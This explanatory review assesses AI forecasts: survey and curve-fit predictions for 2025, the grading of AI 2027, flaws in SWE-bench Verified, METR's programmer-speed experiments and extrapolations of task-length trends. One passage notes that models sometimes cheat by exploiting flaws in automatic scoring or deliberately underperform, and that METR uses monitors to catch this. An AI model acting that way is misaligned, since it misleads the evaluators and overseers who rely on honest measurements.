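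This doesn't prove that skill at short-horizon forecasting is useless over longer horizons. The participants were fairly similar in accuracy, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, both of which would weaken any real correlation. Few of the questions were about AI. Nobody knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are right, so the tournament could test whether accurate forecasters held different beliefs but couldn't test whether those beliefs were better. Skill could carry over even if skilled forecasters disagree.

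Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on AI questions with horizons of six to 24 months, partly to find out which kinds of forecasters to give more weight on longer-range questions. The tournament's results don't yet justify giving anyone's long-range predictions more weight. A better test will come in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. Their horizon is about eight years, so they could show whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over a medium range. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

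### The later expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its LEAP panel about AI more often. Questions in the first three months covered topics including benchmark scores, electricity use and drug discovery. The panel's superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting tournament funded by the US government or earned certification from the company Good Judgment, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

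As with MATH in 2022, progress on the LEAP coding question was faster than forecasters expected. GPT-5.2 reached its score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) about five years earlier than the median expert had expected, compared with three years for the MATH forecasters. By then, published reports had been saying for several years that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Still, one question about a small benchmark is weak evidence that this bias has persisted, and Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in the survey about 2025 were mostly close to the benchmark results.

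## Forecasts of 2025 by survey, by fitted curve and by scenario

The survey was one of three public attempts to forecast AI developments in 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected the answers over the winter of 2024–25. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated scores on three of the benchmarks used in the survey. In April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might develop until it surpasses people at every mental task. A side panel gives numerical forecasts.

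### The AI Digest survey

Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a random sample. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, twelve years earlier than the date AI researchers gave AI Impacts at about the same time. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, finished third.

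| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

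(Where there are two starting scores, the second is from after OpenAI announced o3, partway through the survey.)

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. It did worst on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low, but a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low. A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks were hard but didn't look at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

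The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly offset each other in the combined median. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI, which measured the final 40.7%, never scored o3 above 18.7%.

Some of the outcomes in the table are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

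The survey's other questions were about risks, money and public opinion. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical under its 2023 safety framework, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
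| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier scores for the three resolved questions are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. They average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The question about chemical, biological and similar weapons accounts for most of the error. Respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but a model could also qualify by giving real help to people with only basic training. OpenAI decided whether a model qualified, so forecasters had to predict how cautious the company would be as well as what its technology could do. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that OpenAI's announcement was more of a precaution than a finding.

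The median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was low partly because AI Digest had given respondents an old starting figure. It told them that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the figure given. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the old figure explains less than half of the miss. The rest of the miss arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the forecast implied.

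Respondents would have forecast public concern more accurately by predicting no change. Around 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2024. The median forecast for 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Respondents who spent their time thinking about AI seem to have expected many more people to start thinking about it too.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. The share was 65% for revenue and public concern together, and 58% for revenue alone. All the ranges for a question depend on the same outcome, so seven questions are too few to show that the group was well calibrated. The results do suggest that it was overconfident about revenue and public concern.

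### A line and an S-curve

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts in two steps. The first predicted how highly users would rate the best model on a given date, and the second converted that rating into a benchmark score:

rating = a · date + b

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p · rating + q)))

The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that were the best of their time, because they wanted to predict the frontier. They fitted the S-curve to every model in their data, assuming that models with the same rating get about the same score, whether or not they are leading models.

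Using ratings as an intermediate step has practical advantages. Nearly every public model has a rating, while many lack scores on a particular benchmark, and ratings have no maximum. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others on the site, so the forecast is about a hypothetical model rated a certain number of points above those of early 2025.

In the researchers' tests on 38 older models, this method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. The version with a general capability factor did slightly better, but it needed benchmark scores that many leading models lacked. All the tests used question-and-answer benchmarks, and some involved forecasts only two months ahead. They were therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict, almost a year ahead, the performance of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps.

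The researchers made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, which differ in how much effort developers put into the tools and prompts that improve a model's performance. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, where few people had yet tried to improve the setup, they predicted 55% and 66%.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Fitted curve | Outcome |
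|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 (weak elicitation) | 1.13 |

The curve's forecasts were slightly closer than the crowd's on the first two benchmarks. Its errors of 6 and 16 points were a little worse than the backtest had suggested, which is reasonable for a much longer horizon. The curve and the crowd erred in the same direction both times. Many respondents had extrapolated trends themselves, so a planner who saw both forecasts in early 2025 should not have treated them as independent evidence.

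The survey and the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues can't be compared fairly on RE-Bench. The survey asked for the best score anyone would get, while Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, which METR had run without much tuning. They warned that their forecast of 0.73 might be too conservative. They also expected a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning. AI systems had passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date and close to the early end of the interval.

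### The trouble with SWE-bench Verified

The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified may have been lower than the 90% or so that some forecasters assumed. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real repair to open-source software. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code, which is then run against tests the model hasn't seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one example, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so they reject correct solutions that use a different name. Other tests check for fixes to bugs that the description leaves out.

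That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the survey and the fitted curve both predicted higher scores. Epoch AI had doubted that bad questions were holding scores down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at only 5 to 10%.

Many models had probably been trained on some of the answers, since the repairs are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for certain tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best published score had risen by six points in the previous six months. Memorization alone could produce a gain of that size, though the two figures needn't involve the same problems.

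It is unclear whether the forecasters overestimated how fast AI would get better at programming, or judged that correctly and overlooked the test's broken problems. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since audited that one too and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Passing the tests is also a low standard. Project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass, according to research listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

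### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. In early 2027, AI automates coding at a fictional leading company, which speeds up the company's research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the writers, explains that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they started writing in 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but rescheduling the story's events would have been a lot of work, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. This matters for the grading because events could lag behind the story and still match some of its writers' actual forecasts.

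The project graded the scenario's first nine months in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The basic idea can be written as

pace = actual change / predicted change

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The project counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual score, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace by this simple formula. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, gives the same model's score as 80%, which would be a gain of 8 points, or 62% of the pace. The higher score probably comes from letting the model try several times and picking the best attempt. Neither score is obviously the right one to use,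 and the scenario didn't specify.

| Item | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion |
| Total computing power | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | Possibly behind, since probably nobody had exceeded GPT-4.5 |
| OpenAI's valuation | Behind, reaching $500 billion by October instead of June |
| SWE-bench Verified | Well behind |
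| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Far behind |

The average over categories was between 58% and 66%, which the project summarized as roughly 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The project preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI systems can do. That reason is sensible, but the project gave it after seeing the results.

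The result for the length of coding task that AI could complete also depended on which forecast was used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the project's originally published graph, which contained an error.

The low grade for research speed-up shows a weakness in the grading method, which measures progress from the scenario's starting estimate even if that estimate was wrong. Suppose a scenario has AI raising researchers' speed from 1.3 to 1.5 times normal, but the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up has grown by as much as predicted, but progress measured from the scenario's starting point is zero. Something like this lowered the score for *AI 2027*, because later evidence convinced the project that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the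 grade is arguably too harsh.

The project also used the result to revise its dates:

new date = start + months in the scenario / pace

In the story, coding automation comes about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Coding automation would come in spring 2027 at 84% and in spring 2028 at 58%, so the choice of average shifts the date by almost a year. The project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on, which moved its adjusted range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

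Later in 2026 the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the method. Revenue had moved further ahead, but the project had also dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, and about computing power in late 2025. Some of the increase may therefore come from dropping those predictions. The project named public concern about AI as its largest error. The survey's respondents had also done worse on that subject than a forecast of no change.

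The project judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. Agents appeared, people found them unreliable, and companies adopted them for coding anyway. One passage, about how companies train models, was already true when the scenario came out, and the project admits that the prediction was easy. The project wrongly predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals; it now puts the actual lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that the project never said which company was in front, or how often "frequently updated" meant.

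Grading your own forecasts invites bias even if you are honest, because you choose which score counts, how to weigh the items and how to read vague sentences. Here, some of those choices lowered the grade, and the project published its spreadsheet so that others could disagree. Outsiders reached different verdicts. In July 2025, the LessWrong user wingspan (2025) argued that agents were already behind schedule. A few months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario's projections for computer use accurate.

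Accurate predictions for 2025 would be little evidence for the scenario's main claim, that automated research will make progress accelerate dramatically in 2027. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at an ordinary rate could have predicted much the same 2025. The project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident either way.

### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year from 2022 to 2026 and correctly predicted that companies would keep building larger language models and turn them into popular chatbots. Its horizon of up to five years makes it a medium-range forecast, and few similar forecasts from that time were as accurate.

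He was less accurate on some details. In his story, AI reaches expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He has acknowledged that AI propaganda, an important part of the story, has been less effective than he feared.

The best-known praise for the 2021 scenario comes from Scott Alexander, who may be right but isn't a neutral judge, since he also rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. It is also unclear how unusual the scenario was, because well-informed people in 2021 might have considered much of it the obvious forecast. Readers remember it partly because it aged well, and they forget most scenarios that aged badly.

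### Wider samples

Selection of this kind is less of a problem when forecasters publish a list every year and grade all of it. The State of AI Report (2026) has done this since 2018, with predictions for the following twelve months. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The score rises to 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the predictions come without probabilities. Most are about unusual events, such as a particular company deal, so being right half the time could show skill, but it could also mean that the writers picked some events that were likely anyway. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether the writers were more confident in the predictions that came true.

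The writers think they usually got the direction right and the timing wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which also came true too late to count.

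The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. It counted two from 2025 as right, including one that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The evidence was Kimi K3's first place on a web development ranking, which the report concedes was a lead on only one kind of task. The prediction's wording allowed that grade, but a stricter judge might have called it partly right.

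The predictions made from 2018 to 2024 give only mixed support to the idea that technical progress is easier to forecast than its effects. With half credit, the writers scored 63% on research and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. But they scored 75% on industry, which includes adoption and what companies do, and only 44% on hardware. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one more success in either would have changed its score a lot.

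In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected public predictions, mostly made online. She graded twelve about 2025 and judged one correct and another partly correct. Nine of the other ten expected too much of AI. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Another person expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had expected slow progress.

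This looks like the opposite of the survey result, where forecasters underestimated Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Taylor explains it by much the same selection effect that AI Impacts described for predicted dates of human-level AI, in which people who expect a lot soon are more likely to say so. If a hundred people have forecasts spread evenly around the truth, and only the twenty with the highest forecasts post theirs, a collector will find twenty overestimates. AI Digest put the same questions to everyone who took part, including people who would never have posted a forecast, so its median doesn't depend on who had something striking to say. Its respondents were still unusually interested in AI.

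Some of Taylor's verdicts also ignore how confident the forecasters were. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor marked this false. The forecaster was probably much too confident, but one miss doesn't prove it, since predictions made with 60% confidence should be wrong 40% of the time.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

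The survey's forecasters were predicting a year ahead, but experienced programmers in an experiment by METR misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they were about to do themselves. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects involved. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI.

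| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers got the direction wrong even though the horizon was short, the quantity (hours of work) was easy to define, and they knew the projects well. They barely changed their minds after finishing the work, because none of them could see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A benchmark forecaster who misses by 20 points finds out when the score is published, but these developers would never have learned of their error without the experiment.

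The study was small, and its 95% interval for the increase in time taken runs from 2% to 39%. It covered skilled programmers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both intervals include zero. METR considers even these results unreliable, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because of how developers behaved:

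- Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take twenty.
- Some worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, making this kind of experiment harder to run.

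Other ways of measuring the speed-up give much higher numbers. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but the first experiment showed that such impressions can differ greatly from measured times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

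For most benchmarks, a forecaster can look up the current score before extrapolating. In *AI 2027*, AI makes the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Two people who agree on the rate of growth could still give very different forecasts for that date, because there is no agreed figure for today's speed-up.

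## The trend in task length and its extrapolation through 2026

METR, which ran the experiment on programmers' speed, is better known for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete. Forecasters like this measure because it has no fixed maximum, unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%. It can keep rising as long as somebody can build and time longer tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique from January 2026, reports that the AI Futures Project has called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

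### From timed tasks to a trend line

The trend is in models' 50% task horizon, the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person no more than 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are the eight-hour problems of RE-Bench. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length.

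Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and h is the 50% task horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the model may work much faster.

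The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or about seven months. Kwa and his colleagues noted early on that the trend might have sped up. Fitting the line to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was well above the long-run line.

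The study projected that the task horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers took this to mean AGI within five years. The article argues that the study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

### Twenty hours or 122

In late November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes. The end of 2026 was 402 days away. The long-run doubling time gives

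320 × 2^(402/207) ≈ 1,230 minutes, or 20 hours

When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it also fitted a line to models released since 2024 and got a doubling time of 89 days:

320 × 2^(402/89) ≈ 7,330 minutes, or 122 hours

| Models in METR's fit | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first suite | 207 days | 20 hours | September 2028 |
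| 2024 only, first suite | 143 days | 37 hours | November 2027 |
| Since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 122 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year changes a 13-month forecast sixfold. The confidence interval does not reflect this. Its limits of 166 and 240 days give forecasts of 29 and 17 hours, a range that excludes the other three rows of the table. The interval accounts for sampling variation in tasks and attempts, but not for the possibility that the growth rate changed over the period.

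Both windows were reasonable choices. The long one includes more models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, while the short one reflects the methods developers were using at the time. One of those methods was reinforcement learning, which developers had recently started to scale up from a very small share of their computing power. They could multiply that share quickly for a year or two but not much longer, so the fast trend might have been real but about to end.

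### Cotra's forecast and the models of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR published the 89-day figure. Her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that she extrapolated the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours, then raised her estimate because recent progress might be faster (Cotra, 2026). From a starting horizon of 320 minutes, her median implies a doubling time of about 185 days and her 80th percentile implies about 138 days, so she gave less than a 20% chance to growth as fast as METR's newest fit.

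Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours and then, after correcting a modelling error, at about 12, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That was already half of Cotra's median, with more than ten months left in the year. She didn't take the number literally, but of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

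On 5 March Cotra withdrew the forecast. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. This moved her forecast from close to the long-run trend to close to the recent one.

METR's next estimate, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March, also favoured the recent trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, while one that doubles every 207 days reaches it in mid-October. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

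One team also underestimated how quickly the time horizon would grow for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team expected this horizon to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had nearly saturated this set of tasks too, which made the estimate uncertain, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour.

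### Why nobody can score the forecast cleanly

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves. If a model solves nearly everything, a horizon of 30 hours fits its results almost as well as one of 100, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply. This is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the estimate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy B. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted the estimate was "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

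The suite has never had many long tasks. The January revision expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for December to February, METR already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". A few tasks can also distort an estimate in the middle of the range. The first suite had only about six tasks of two to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them, so its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, even though it solved more than half of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

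The human times are also uncertain, and those for the longest tasks are the most likely to be guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included, using code written mostly by AI. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

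The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log(k · h) = log k + log h

If the error is the same at every task length, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope does change if the error grows or shrinks with task length, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Even a stable slope doesn't help much in forecasting the horizon on a particular date, because that also requires the right level.

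Models sometimes cheat, passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of doing the work. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. This choice can change the estimated horizon a great deal near the top of the suite, where a few tasks decide the result. METR uses automated monitors to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

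Because there is no reliable direct measurement above 16 hours, some people have estimated the horizon indirectly. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this estimate refers to the 50% horizon, it is within Cotra's original range and well below the figure in her retraction. But the method assumes that the relation between index and horizon holds beyond the models used to establish it.

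### Changing the tasks changes the trend

METR replaced its suite partway through the trend, so forecasters need to know whether an hour on the old suite means the same as an hour on the new one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint with data up to August, compared seven models that METR had measured on both. He fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 · log₂(old horizon)

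If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose horizon is twice another's on the old suite has one 2.3 times as long as the other's on the new suite. A doubling time of 143 days on the old suite would appear as about 119 days on the new one, with no change in the models. This could explain some, but not all, of the difference between METR's 143-day and 89-day figures.

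Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the 119 days could be anything from 103 to 140. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models measured on both suites. He also treated the old horizons as exact, though they are uncertain too.

He had tried to forecast AI milestones from training compute but gave up because too few models had the necessary data. Of the 62 models in his sample, only seven had both a published compute estimate and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate.

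Costa's other main finding is that 52 of his 71 quantitative observations (73%) came from METR. Any flaw in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52, so they can't confirm one another as independent measurements could. METR's share is this high partly because he counted its 50% and 80% horizons separately for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would reduce the share to 58%, still a majority.

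Equal proportional increases in human task time may not mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so progress from three minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

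The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth from 40 minutes to about five hours by November 2025, because that growth, with a doubling time of roughly four months, was on the harder part of the scale.

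### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what the trend means for real work. A program scores every METR task, so the goal has to be clear from the start. The model has nobody to coordinate or compete with, resources are seldom tight, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa and his colleagues listed these differences themselves. Witkin thinks they make the tasks so contrived that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He also says the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

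In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected human time as a measure of difficulty (Marcus). METR's data partly support the measure. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded across all the tasks, but only about half when the tasks that take only seconds were excluded, and forecasts for 2026 depend on the long tasks.

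Kwa and colleagues also tested whether their results carried over to messier work. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features of real projects, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. A second test used repairs to METR's own software, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as they took the software's maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a 16-hour horizon might correspond to only one to three hours for someone who knows the code well.

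AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks in October was therefore roughly two to three hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured in March for a different company's model. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

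Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons people infer from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap comes from the inference. METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The known difference between contractors and maintainers could explain the 15-fold gap but not the 27-fold one. The models the companies used in the autumn should also have been better than Mythos Preview.

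Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the METR trend, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew little from June to October. In the table, however, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Both can be true if agents are improving faster on long tasks they sometimes complete than at completing short ones reliably. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work, which would hide some progress.

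### From long tasks to automated research

Cotra suspects that task length will stop being a meaningful measure before AI can do AI research, the milestone many people extrapolate the trend to predict. A project that takes a person a year is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, whereas a one-hour task is hard to divide between people. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might plan the work and others carry it out, and together they could complete projects of almost any size. She doubts this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, the step from two-week tasks to year-long ones could be much smaller than the trend line implies.

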